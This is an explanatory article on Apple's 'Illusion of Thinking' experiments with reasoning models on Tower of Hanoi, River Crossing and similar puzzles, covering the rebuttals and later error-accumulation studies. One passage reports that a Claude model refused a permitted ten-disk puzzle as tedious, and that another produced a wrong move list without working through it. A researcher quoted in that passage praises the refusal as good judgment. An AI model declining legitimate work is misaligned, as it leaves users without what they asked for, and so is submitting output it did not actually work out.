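# Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" and the dispute over whether reasoning models reason

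## What Apple's researchers tested and what they found

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a set of experiments on reasoning models, which are AI language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They reported that these models solve small versions of simple puzzles but almost never solve the same puzzles past a certain size. Critics replied within days that some of the tests were faulty. Sceptics of language models took the paper as evidence that such systems will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

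The authors are Parshin Shojaee (then an Apple intern), Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh, Maxwell Horton, Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar. They first posted *The Illusion of Thinking* online without peer review. It passed review later that year and was a poster at the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. By then they had revised the text in response to critics.

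### Reasoning models and the trouble with maths tests

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2022 researchers noticed that models answer simple logic and maths problems better if the prompt contains worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning models write out the intermediate steps without such a prompt, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) explains. The first was OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Developers train them to do this largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kind of output that led to correct answers more likely. The text before the final answer is called the reasoning trace.

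These models scored well on maths and coding tests, and some researchers saw them as a big step towards more general AI. The Apple group wanted to know where the gains came from. Training might have taught the models to reason better, but they also wrote far more tokens per problem and might have seen much of the test material before. Problems from well-known tests circulate on the web with their solutions, so a high score may partly reflect memory, a problem known as contamination. The usual tests also grade only the final answer, not the trace.

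The researchers had some evidence for the worry about contamination. They compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on three sets of maths problems, giving each the same total number of tokens. Ordinary models write shorter answers, so they got more attempts. The researchers scored the results with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. The two kinds of model performed about equally on MATH-500, a standard set. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME.

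That pattern could mean that the 2025 problems were harder, since long reasoning should help more on harder problems, or that the older problems had leaked into the training data. People did better on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, while the models did worse, which may point to a leak. The researchers offered this only as a possibility, and the comparison can't settle the question because different students took each contest. They decided to test the models on problems whose difficulty they could set themselves.

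### The four puzzles

Each puzzle has a size, N, that an experimenter can increase one step at a time without changing the rules, and a short program can check every move.

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move the whole stack to the third peg. Only the top disk of a stack may move, one at a time, and it may never land on a smaller disk. The models had to write each move as three numbers: the disk (1 is the smallest), the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to, with the pegs numbered 0, 1 and 2. The prompt included a solution for three disks as an example.

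| Move | Answer format | Peg 0 (bottom to top) | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | `[1, 0, 2]` | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | `[2, 0, 1]` | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | `[1, 2, 1]` | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | `[3, 0, 2]` | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | `[1, 1, 0]` | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | `[2, 1, 2]` | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | `[1, 0, 2]` | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

Moves 1 to 3 shift the two smaller disks out of the way, move 4 takes the largest disk to its destination, and moves 5 to 7 put the smaller two back on top. The same method works for any number of disks. If T(N) is the number of moves for N disks, then T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, and since one disk takes one move, T(N) = 2^N − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. "The Illusion of Thinking" includes puzzles with 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, and larger ones.

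Checker Jumping is played on a row of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue on the right and one empty square between them. The goal is to swap the positions of the two colours. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump over exactly one checker of the other colour to reach it, but it can never move backward. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves, because every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N^2 jumps, and the remaining distance takes 2N slides. That makes 3 moves with one checker of each colour and 24 with four of each.

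River Crossing is a version of an old family of puzzles about getting quarrelsome parties over a river. N actors and their N agents share a boat that can't cross empty. No actor may be with somebody else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. Three pairs need 11 crossings. (From six pairs up the three-seat boat can't get everyone over at all, a flaw that critics soon found.)

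In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target arrangement by moving one block at a time from the top of a stack to another stack or an empty space. The task was to find the shortest solution, whose length grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. The largest puzzles had more than 40 blocks.

### How the tests ran

To find out what reasoning training adds, Shojaee and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. They also compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. Anthropic and DeepSeek let users see the models' reasoning traces. OpenAI did not, so the researchers tested its o3-mini, at medium and high effort settings, only for accuracy and trace length. They also limited their tests of a smaller model derived from R1 to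 those two measures.

Each model got 25 tries at each size of each puzzle, and the researchers left out answers that weren't in the required format. A model that fails all 25 times could still have a true success rate of around 10%, so a score of zero means that success is rare at best. The Claude and DeepSeek models had a budget of 64,000 tokens per response, which had to cover both the trace and the answer. None of the models could write and run code, so they had to write every move as text. The prompt also told them to write out the complete list of moves for any solution they considered along the way. This later let the researchers check the traces, but it also made long puzzles more laborious to think through.

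A simulator then carried out the moves in each answer. For each Tower of Hanoi move, it checked that both pegs existed, that the first one held a disk, that the disk named in the answer was on top, and that it would not land on a smaller one. A longer solution than necessary still passed, but a single illegal move failed the whole answer. An answer that went wrong at move 900 of 1,023 scored the same as one that went wrong at move 2, so the researchers also recorded where the first error occurred.

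### What happened as the puzzles grew

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. This happened to all five reasoning models, at larger sizes than for the ordinary models, and the exact size depended on the model and the puzzle. Allowing more attempts did not help. When the researchers repeated the pass@k comparison on the puzzles, giving both kinds of model equal tokens, neither solved the large ones at any token budget they tried.

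At first, the models wrote longer traces as the puzzles got harder. More surprisingly, the traces began to get shorter near the puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed, although most runs were nowhere near the token limit. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. "The Illusion of Thinking" interprets it as a limit on how much extra thinking can help these models. But token counts show only that the models stopped early, which could have several causes.

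The researchers also examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces. They extracted every candidate solution, checked it with the simulator, and recorded its position in the trace. On easy puzzles, the model tended to find a correct solution early and then produce wrong ones. On medium-difficulty puzzles, it produced wrong solutions first and a correct one late. On hard puzzles, it produced no correct solutions. In Tower of Hanoi, the easy puzzles had one to three disks, the medium-difficulty ones four to seven, and the hard ones eight or more.

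Two annotated traces that Apple's researchers later added to the appendix illustrate this. In one, a model solves Tower of Hanoi with two disks, which takes three moves, and then goes over the same three moves at least six more times. Some of that rechecking concerns an apparent typo in the prompt's description of the goal, so not all of it is needless. In the other, a model attempts River Crossing with two pairs. It rejects legal positions, then misses a violation at its third move and concludes that everyone has crossed safely. The standard prompt for that puzzle includes a correct five-move solution for two pairs as a format example.

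Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that a model's reasoning trace is not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University found in 2025 that a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task when the researchers replaced its correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones. So it is clear where correct solutions appear in Claude's traces, but much less clear that the model found them at those points.

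The researchers then put the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt as pseudocode, so the model only had to follow the steps: move the smaller disks aside, move the largest, and put the others back on top of it. Accuracy did not improve, and the collapse came at about the same size. This surprised the researchers, since working out a method should take much more computation than applying one. But the models probably knew the method already, because Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise and the model recites the algorithm from memory in the two-disk trace. If so, the experiment doesn't tell us much about whether models can use instructions that are new to them. It does suggest that on this puzzle they have trouble carrying out the steps without error, since they failed even when given a correct method.

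Solution length alone doesn't explain the failures either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. With ten disks, its first mistake often came only around move 100, whereas in River Crossing it got no further than about move 4. Across the models, accuracy was above 50% on Tower of Hanoi puzzles of roughly 100 moves and near zero on River Crossing puzzles of roughly 10. The researchers suspected that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because they are scarce on the web. They did not test this, and the puzzles differ in other ways too. Tower of Hanoi can be solved with a simple recipe that requires no trial and error, while River Crossing takes some searching.

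Even within one puzzle, the models could get through more than 100 moves with eight disks, yet in some runs with 15 disks they went wrong before move 50. A program that follows the algorithm would do equally well in both cases. On average, reasoning models got further than ordinary ones before their first mistake, but their results varied more from run to run, and on the largest puzzles an ordinary model sometimes went longer without a mistake than its reasoning counterpart.

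### What the authors concluded

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They end the abstract on Apple's research site by raising "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities". This language is strong but more careful than the paper's title. They did not claim to have shown that reasoning models never reason, and they credited the models with an advantage on medium-sized puzzles.

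"The Illusion of Thinking" is weakest where it infers a fundamental limit from its measurements. The experiments covered a handful of models from early 2025. Their shared collapse could come from something basic in how such models work or from something the next round of training would fix, and results from one generation of models aren't enough to determine which.

In the limitations section, the researchers acknowledged that the puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and may not represent real-world problems or ones that depend on knowledge. They used most of the models through the companies' interfaces, so they could not examine the models' internal workings. They also noted that a simulator can check every step of a puzzle with exact rules, which may not be feasible in less structured domains. They did not list the all-or-nothing grading or the requirement to write out every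 move as limitations, though much of the later argument was about both.

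## The rebuttals of June 2025 and Apple's reply

The most widely shared answer to Apple's paper was Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), posted on 10 June. Lawsen worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He listed "C. Opus" of Anthropic as first author, meaning Claude Opus, one of the company's language models. Claude did most of the writing, while Lawsen supplied the idea, ran the experiments and noticed the flaw in the River Crossing puzzle. The preprint site doesn't accept AI authors, so the corrected version, which he posted within days, leaves out Claude's name.

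Some readers took the paper for an official response from Anthropic. RCR Wireless had to correct its article *Anthropic fires back* after overlooking the author line. Lawsen then explained in an essay that he had meant the paper as a joke, and wrote on X that he had expected the first author's name to give it away. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a passage from the essay in which a researcher tells Lawsen that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality. The paper he had intended as "obvious satire" apparently looked like ordinary research, and he realised he had "messed up". He also said that the paper was full of errors, according to The Decoder, and that going viral was "kind of scary".

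Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, emphasized this in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, where he called the rebuttal an "error-ridden joke" and wrote that Apple's conclusions still looked basically correct. But an argument can be sound even if its author was joking, and Lawsen argues seriously in the corrected version. His objection to River Crossing is entirely sound. His argument about the length of the answers holds only for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. His other points have some merit but little evidence.

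### Were the answers too long to write?

Lawsen argued that the larger Tower of Hanoi solutions did not fit into the 64,000 tokens available to most of the models Apple tested. In the first version, he assumed that a model had to rewrite its whole list of moves at every step, with one more move each time. Apple's prompt could just about be read that way, since it asked for complete lists in the trace too. A solution of M moves then requires writing 1 + 2 + … + M moves, or roughly M²/2. At 10 tokens per move, that is about 5M² tokens. N disks take M = 2^N − 1 moves, so the total is about 5(2^N − 1)^2.

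Lawsen derived a limit of 7 to 8 disks from this and presented it as the explanation for the collapse in accuracy that Apple had seen near that size. But by his own formula, seven disks would take 80,645 tokens, so the largest puzzle that fits into 64,000 has six. The assumption behind the formula was also wrong. Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 solved about 18% of its eight-disk puzzles within the same budget, which would have been impossible if each had taken the more than 300,000 tokens that the formula gives.

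Commenters soon pointed out that the models write the final list only once. Lawsen accepted this and recalculated. (He added that the mistaken assumption had come from a human who read a draft. Claude had originally assumed that the tokens grow in proportion to the number of moves, which is right.) The two methods of counting give very different totals:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens if the list is repeated at every step | Tokens if the list appears once |
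|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 19,845 | 630 |
| 7 | 127 | 80,645 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 325,125 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 5.2 million | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 84 million | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 335 million | 81,910 |

On the corrected count, no model with a budget of 64,000 tokens could have solved 13 disks or more, however well it reasoned. Apple had included such puzzles, and a score of zero on them doesn't show whether a model can reason. The list of moves for 12 disks fits in the budget once, but a model that wrote it out in both the trace and the answer would need 81,900 tokens.

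None of this explains the failures at eight disks, where the answer takes 2,550 tokens and a model has room to write it 25 times. Marcus made this point within days in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He called the length objection a partial truth that Apple's researchers should have addressed, but said it could not account for the overall pattern. Apple's researchers gave much the same answer in an appendix to their November revision.

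Lawsen acknowledged in the corrected version that the collapse comes well before the token limit. He kept his conclusion but changed the reason for it, suggesting instead that the models misjudge how much they can write and stop too soon.

### Models that decline to write it all out

Lawsen's evidence for this was a single screenshot from an X user. It showed a model stopping partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution, writing that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long. The computational linguist Sukhareva objected in *On Illusion of Thinking* that this is an anecdote, and that even the person who posted the screenshot had not called Apple's paper flawed.

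Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, had better evidence because he reran part of the experiment. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task took too many tokens to do by hand. It then gave the correct algorithm, followed by a wrong list of moves in the required format, without working through the moves first. When Chan gave the puzzle to the newer Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's chat app, it regularly refused to try. It described the ten-disk version as tedious and error-prone.

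This offers a simple explanation for the shrinking reasoning traces, which the Apple team had attributed to a limit in the models. Chan thought the models recognised that they were bad at carrying out thousands of steps by hand and looked for another way. He called this "evidence of good judgment" in a passage that The Decoder quotes. He suggested the habit might come from training on maths problems and coding tasks, where working through an algorithm by hand for hundreds of steps is rarely a good strategy.

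Apple's researchers could point to where the mistakes occur. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically comes around move 40 to 50 of 255. A model that ran out of room, or stopped to save space, would leave an incomplete list of correct moves. These lists contain illegal moves early on, so truncation can't be the main cause of the failures.

Early mistakes don't count against Chan's account in the same way, though. A model that refuses to work through the puzzle, then writes a list because the prompt requires one, would probably go wrong early too. Eight disks is harder for him to explain, because Claude's traces contained almost no correct solutions at that size, yet he reported refusals only from nine. Something else must be causing the failures at eight, perhaps small slips that become likely over a few hundred moves. Chan also didn't report how often the model refused, so his rerun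 shows that refusals happen but not how much of the collapse they explain.

### A puzzle with no solution

Lawsen and Chan both pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat that holds three people. Apple had tested the models on such puzzles and scored the models as failing them.

Counting the actors and agents on each bank shows why. If there are any agents on a bank, every actor there needs their own agent present, so that bank can't hold more actors than agents. When there are agents on both banks, this rule applies to both, so each bank must hold only complete pairs. The boat can then carry either one pair across or all the agents on one bank at once. Taking one pair over and bringing one pair back leaves the same number of pairs on each bank.

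With six pairs, the first crossing that splits up the agents can take at most three of them, which leaves at least three pairs behind. The boat has to come back, and the only return trip that doesn't undo the split brings a pair, so the starting bank then has at least four pairs. The remaining four agents would have to cross together, but the boat seats only three. With five pairs, the same sequence leaves three agents, who can all fit in the boat.

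Lawsen went further and wrote that the models got zero for correctly recognising that these puzzles had no solution, but he showed no examples of a model doing so. A reply that only declared the puzzle impossible may not have been scored at all, because Apple filtered out badly formatted answers. The impossible puzzles still didn't belong in the test, because they had no right answer for the simulator to accept.

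Apple's researchers dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles in November and replied that the models already fail with three pairs, which is solvable. Sukhareva had made the same argument in June, while calling the unsolvable puzzles the paper's biggest weakness. It is a good reply, because removing those puzzles doesn't change the point at which the models collapse on River Crossing.

It is less clear why three pairs should be so hard. Chan doubted the Apple group's guess that such puzzles were scarce in the training data, since solutions for three pairs are easy to find on the web, including on Wikipedia, under the older names "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". Claude should have got this puzzle right if it had just been reciting its training data, so Chan took the failure as a sign that the model was actually trying to solve it.

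But when Chan used one of the familiar names instead of actors and agents, the models seemed to do a lot better. Sometimes Claude gave a correct final answer after a trace that had failed to find one. Chan was otherwise critical of Apple's paper, but he considered this the best argument in its favour because it suggests that the models were remembering a solution. A solver working only from the rules should do equally well whatever the travellers are called. Chan reported the improvement as an impression, without success rates, but it is closer to what Apple's researchers wanted to show than their own results with six pairs.

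### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked models to solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks by writing a function in Lua, a small programming language, that prints the solution, instead of listing the moves themselves. A full list would have taken about 328,000 tokens. The models answered in under 5,000, and he reported "very high accuracy".

He gave no success rate or number of trials, and said in a footnote that his budget didn't allow enough trials for a solid statistical result. He also described these as the models Apple had tested, but of the four he named (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5), only the first was in Apple's study.

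The result is still easy to believe, because the same program works for three disks or 15, so a larger puzzle is no harder. Sukhareva objected that the models had probably memorised the code, which is widely available online. Marcus compared the exercise to a maths exam in which a student who is asked to integrate by hand can't answer that software would do it, because the teacher wants to find out whether the student understands integration. Chan, however, thought that a model does understand the puzzle if it can write the program, explain the method and suggest a shorter form of answer, even if it can't write out every move.

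Both sides could accept that the models know the procedure for Tower of Hanoi but can't reliably carry it out step by step in long solutions. Apple's test with the algorithm in the prompt had already suggested this. Lawsen's test adds evidence that the failures on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles don't come from ignorance of the method. He didn't try it on River Crossing or Blocks World, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of those puzzles.

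### Long puzzles and hard puzzles

Lawsen's last objection was to Apple's comparison of different puzzles by the number of moves in a solution, which the researchers called compositional depth. He argued that this confuses tedious puzzles with difficult ones. Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each is easy to choose. On odd-numbered moves, the smallest disk goes to the next peg in a fixed cycle, and on even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. River Crossing takes fewer moves, but finding them requires some searching.

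Apple's team answered in the revised paper that this difference matters little at the sizes where the models fail. They argued that an 11-move River Crossing puzzle has far less to search through than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle. This is correct, since three pairs and a boat can be in at most 128 arrangements, most of them illegal, while eight disks on three pegs can be in 6,561. It is therefore odd for a model that can search at all to fail at three pairs. But the comparison treats Tower of Hanoi as a search problem, and a model that knows the rule doesn't need to search. Shojaee and colleagues also conceded much of Lawsen's point by writing that they use complexity mostly to follow a model within one puzzle, not to compare puzzles.

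Lawsen's own treatment of difficulty had mistakes. In the first version he listed River Crossing as NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. He put Blocks World in PSPACE, a class that includes problems thought to be harder still. Chan noticed that neither claim had a citation. He thought the Blocks World label was plainly wrong, since Apple's simulator checks solutions easily. The River Crossing label applies to a general version with arbitrary rules about who may travel with whom, and he doubted that it held for the version with actors and agents. In the corrected version Lawsen left River Crossing out of the comparison and wrote that a fast method can find a nearly shortest solution to Blocks World, but that finding the shortest is NP-hard.

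He also complained about Apple's Blocks World prompt, which he quoted as asking for the "minimum sequence of moves", although the simulator accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the instruction would search for the shortest solution when a longer one would have passed. The quoted words appear in Apple's earlier text but not in the prompt in the November text. The earlier Checker Jumping prompt also asked for the minimum, but this made no difference because checkers can't move backward, so every solution has the same length.

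It is uncertain how much the instruction hurt the models on Blocks World. NP-hardness describes the problem across all possible arrangements of blocks, but Apple always used the same regular pattern. The blocks start in alphabetical order in two stacks and end interleaved in one, so a solver that spots the pattern has much less to work out. Nobody in the exchange ran the obvious test of repeating the puzzle with the word removed.

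### What Apple changed in November

In the revision of 20 November 2025, Apple's researchers removed all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and all River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. To illustrate how erratic the models are, they now compare 12 disks with ten instead of 15 with eight. They also now describe the shrinking traces as a common pattern in most experiments, rather than a consistent one across all three models.

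They added a test with random sampling turned off, and reported that giving models the algorithm had not helped on Checker Jumping either. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence than the one for Tower of Hanoi, because the algorithm works by trying moves and backtracking when they fail, so the model still has to search for the solution.

Shojaee and colleagues maintained their main finding. The collapses begin at around eight disks on Tower of Hanoi and at three pairs on River Crossing, so neither depended on the puzzles they had withdrawn. They also still described the failures as "fundamental limitations" in how consistently models apply a procedure as a puzzle grows.

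## Later experiments on why models fail at long puzzles

Several groups have tried to find out why models fail even at the puzzles Apple kept. On Tower of Hanoi, models seem to fail mostly because they make mistakes while carrying out a method they already have. They seem to fail at River Crossing for a different reason.

### Do small errors add up?

The simplest explanation is that a model occasionally gets a move wrong, and a longer solution gives it more chances to make a mistake. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, then a solution of T moves is right with probability p^T. If p is 0.998, or one mistake in 500 moves, the model would solve 94% of puzzles with five disks (31 moves), 78% with seven (127 moves), 60% with eight (255 moves) and 13% with ten (1,023 moves). So accuracy can fall sharply as a few disks are added, even without any special limit on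 reasoning.

The actual drop was more sudden than that. In Apple's plots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy is a little under 80% at seven disks and close to zero at eight. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so a constant error rate would make the accuracy at eight roughly the square of the accuracy at seven, or about 60%. A constant error rate doesn't fit the position of the mistakes either. A rate of one in 40 moves would explain why the first wrong move with eight disks came around move 40, but Claude would then have failed more than half of the five-disk puzzles, which it solved almost perfectly. Either mistakes become more frequent on larger puzzles, or the model starts doing something different.

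Some critics blamed the failures on random sampling. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it sometimes writes an unlikely token. Shojaee and colleagues tested this explanation by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. In Tower of Hanoi, it collapsed at eight disks. With sampling, it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. In Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero and at 30 with sampling.

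This makes unlucky draws a poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out small errors in general, because a model can also rate a wrong token as the most likely. The test also amounts to little more than a single trial, since there is only one eight-disk puzzle and a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer to it every time. A model that succeeds 18% of the time would usually fail a single trial. The Blocks World result suggests that temperature zero itself does some harm, because a model that can solve much larger puzzles under normal sampling shouldn't need luck to rearrange four blocks.

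### A steeper curve

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data badly. They trace the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Each step of a repetitive task depends on only a few of those tokens, but the model also gives some weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors tend to push in the same direction and build up as the task gets longer, and the answer goes wrong when their total crosses a threshold.

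In their formula, the error has q components, where q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Each component follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a spread proportional to c, the length of the task. The answer is right if the squares of the components add up to less than the square of the threshold. The probability of that is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

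Here r is a noise rate, Γ is the gamma function, and γ is the integral that defines Γ, cut off at γ's second argument. When q is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). Accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls quickly. The table compares this curve with the one for a constant error rate. Each is set to pass through 78% at 127 moves.

| Moves | Constant error rate | Formula with q = 2 | Formula with q = 5 |
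|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 94% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 127 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 255 | 60% | 31% | 12% |

This is much closer to Claude's drop, though reaching almost zero at 255 moves would take a larger q. The comparison is only illustrative, because Raju and Netrapalli did not test Claude. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including arithmetic, reversing lists and Tower of Hanoi.

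Their Tower of Hanoi test always had ten disks, and they asked for only the first c moves, so they could make the task longer without making the puzzle bigger. They numbered the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless, and told the models to choose each disk by writing the move number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 6 is 110 in binary, so the last 1 is in the second place from the right and the second-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the formula fitted the decline well.

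Raju and Netrapalli take the good fit as evidence that the collapse comes from accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning. Their experiment shows that following a simple rule for long enough can produce a collapse, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Many curves have this general shape, and a version in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and worked only when the prompt made the model follow a fixed method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model otherwise uses different methods for numbers of different lengths.

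Another of their experiments supports the attention account more directly. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers in which each digit was tagged with its position, which should make it easier to attend to the right digits. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

### Asking for one move at a time

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models fail because they write so many moves in one answer. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asked for the next few moves, and repeated this from the resulting position. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up.

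No single answer was long, so limits on output can't explain these failures. But nothing in the set-up caught mistakes, so one bad answer still ruined the whole attempt. The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns and share a record of the moves. This approach did worse, and its problems began at four disks. The pair mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

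In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Su, Marques and colleagues connected the models to a program that carried out each move, blocked illegal ones and reported the new position. The models no longer had to keep track of the disks, yet they collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They tended to get stuck in loops. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated its earlier move about 40% of the time.

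Su and colleagues conclude that models that appear to reason are largely repeating high-probability patterns. Their experiment is a poor test of that for reasoning models because only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both in their ordinary modes, played against the program. They also ran each setting only once. The prompt included every earlier move, so it kept getting longer even though the model needed only the current position to choose the next move.

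In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) removed the history and added error correction. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without reasoning training. Each call gave it a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead, discarding any that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens because these often came from confused attempts. It solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

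Voting helps so much because it makes a wrong move far less likely. Suppose a model gives the right move with probability p and has only one wrong alternative. If voting continues until one move leads by k votes, the right move wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p at 0.998 and k at 3, the wrong move wins about 8 times in a billion, and the chance of getting through all million moves is over 99%. Without voting, that chance is effectively zero. The lead needed to keep the chance of success steady grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

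This assumes that the right answer is the most common one and that mistakes are mostly independent. Both assumptions held well enough here. In two test runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model never got the same position wrong twice.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got a single move wrong, and found that the rate hardly changed with more disks. This is probably the best clue to why models collapse on Tower of Hanoi. Choosing a move is no harder in a large puzzle than in a small one, so the difficulty comes from making many moves in a row. The experiment didn't test planning, though, because the prompt supplied the strategy and an outside program kept track of the position.

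### Moves that voting can't fix

The same approach works less well on Checker Jumping. Apple gave models an algorithm for this puzzle too, and it did not help. That result countered the objection that supplying the algorithm had failed on Tower of Hanoi only because the models already knew it. But the test did not separate execution from search, because the Checker Jumping algorithm involved backtracking.

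Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, separated the two more cleanly. Their prompt listed the patterns that lead to a dead end and explained that any legal move that avoids them will do. A model following this rule never has to backtrack. They tested calls for single moves, the same calls with voting, and their own method, LEAD. These are the success rates for OpenAI's o4-mini over 50 runs:

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Single moves | With voting | LEAD |
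|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Most moves were easy, but the models got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting made errors on those moves more likely, because the most common answer was wrong. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 show how much a few positions can matter. With voting, it solved every puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour and 96% of those with 16, but none with 15 or 17.

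The most common mistake was writing out the board incorrectly after a move. In long rows of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave out a red one and GPT-5.2 to add a blue one. Different models had trouble with different positions, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine which moves are hard. The answer format may partly explain these mistakes, since Apple had asked only for the moves, not the board after each one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers could help, but did not test this.

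LEAD gives the model a little more context. When the single-move answers disagree, it prompts the model for the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then takes a vote on the disputed move. A model often gets a hard move right when it reaches that move partway through a sequence. With LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with up to 16 checkers of each colour and 80% of those with 17. The largest puzzle takes 323 moves, and each solution used about 44 million tokens.

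Splitting a task into single moves removes earlier work that could distract a model, but it also removes context that could help the model notice a mistake. GPT-5.2 did better on some larger puzzles when it could write any number of moves before starting afresh from the new position.

### Why River Crossing is different

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on River Crossing, using only solvable puzzles. The model did well whenever the boat held two or four people, even with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It did worst with a three-seat boat and four or five pairs, with five being the hardest.

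They say that Apple's poor results on this puzzle came from testing unsolvable cases. This can't be the whole explanation because the models Apple tested had already failed with three pairs and a two-seat boat, which is solvable. Gemini, which Apple had not tested, succeeded with two-seat boats when given nearly the same prompts, so the difference probably lies in the models. Gemini may be better at searching for a solution, or it may have memorized this well-known puzzle. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

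The success with 100 pairs is also less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can come back, repeatedly, without anyone being left without their own agent. This takes 197 crossings but no search. With three seats and five pairs, the solution is much shorter, but few sequences work. The number of moves alone is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do. Gemini could produce nearly 200 correct steps of the 100-pair puzzle because the pattern repeats, but it failed at a similar length on Tower of Hanoi, where the right move keeps changing with the position of the disks.

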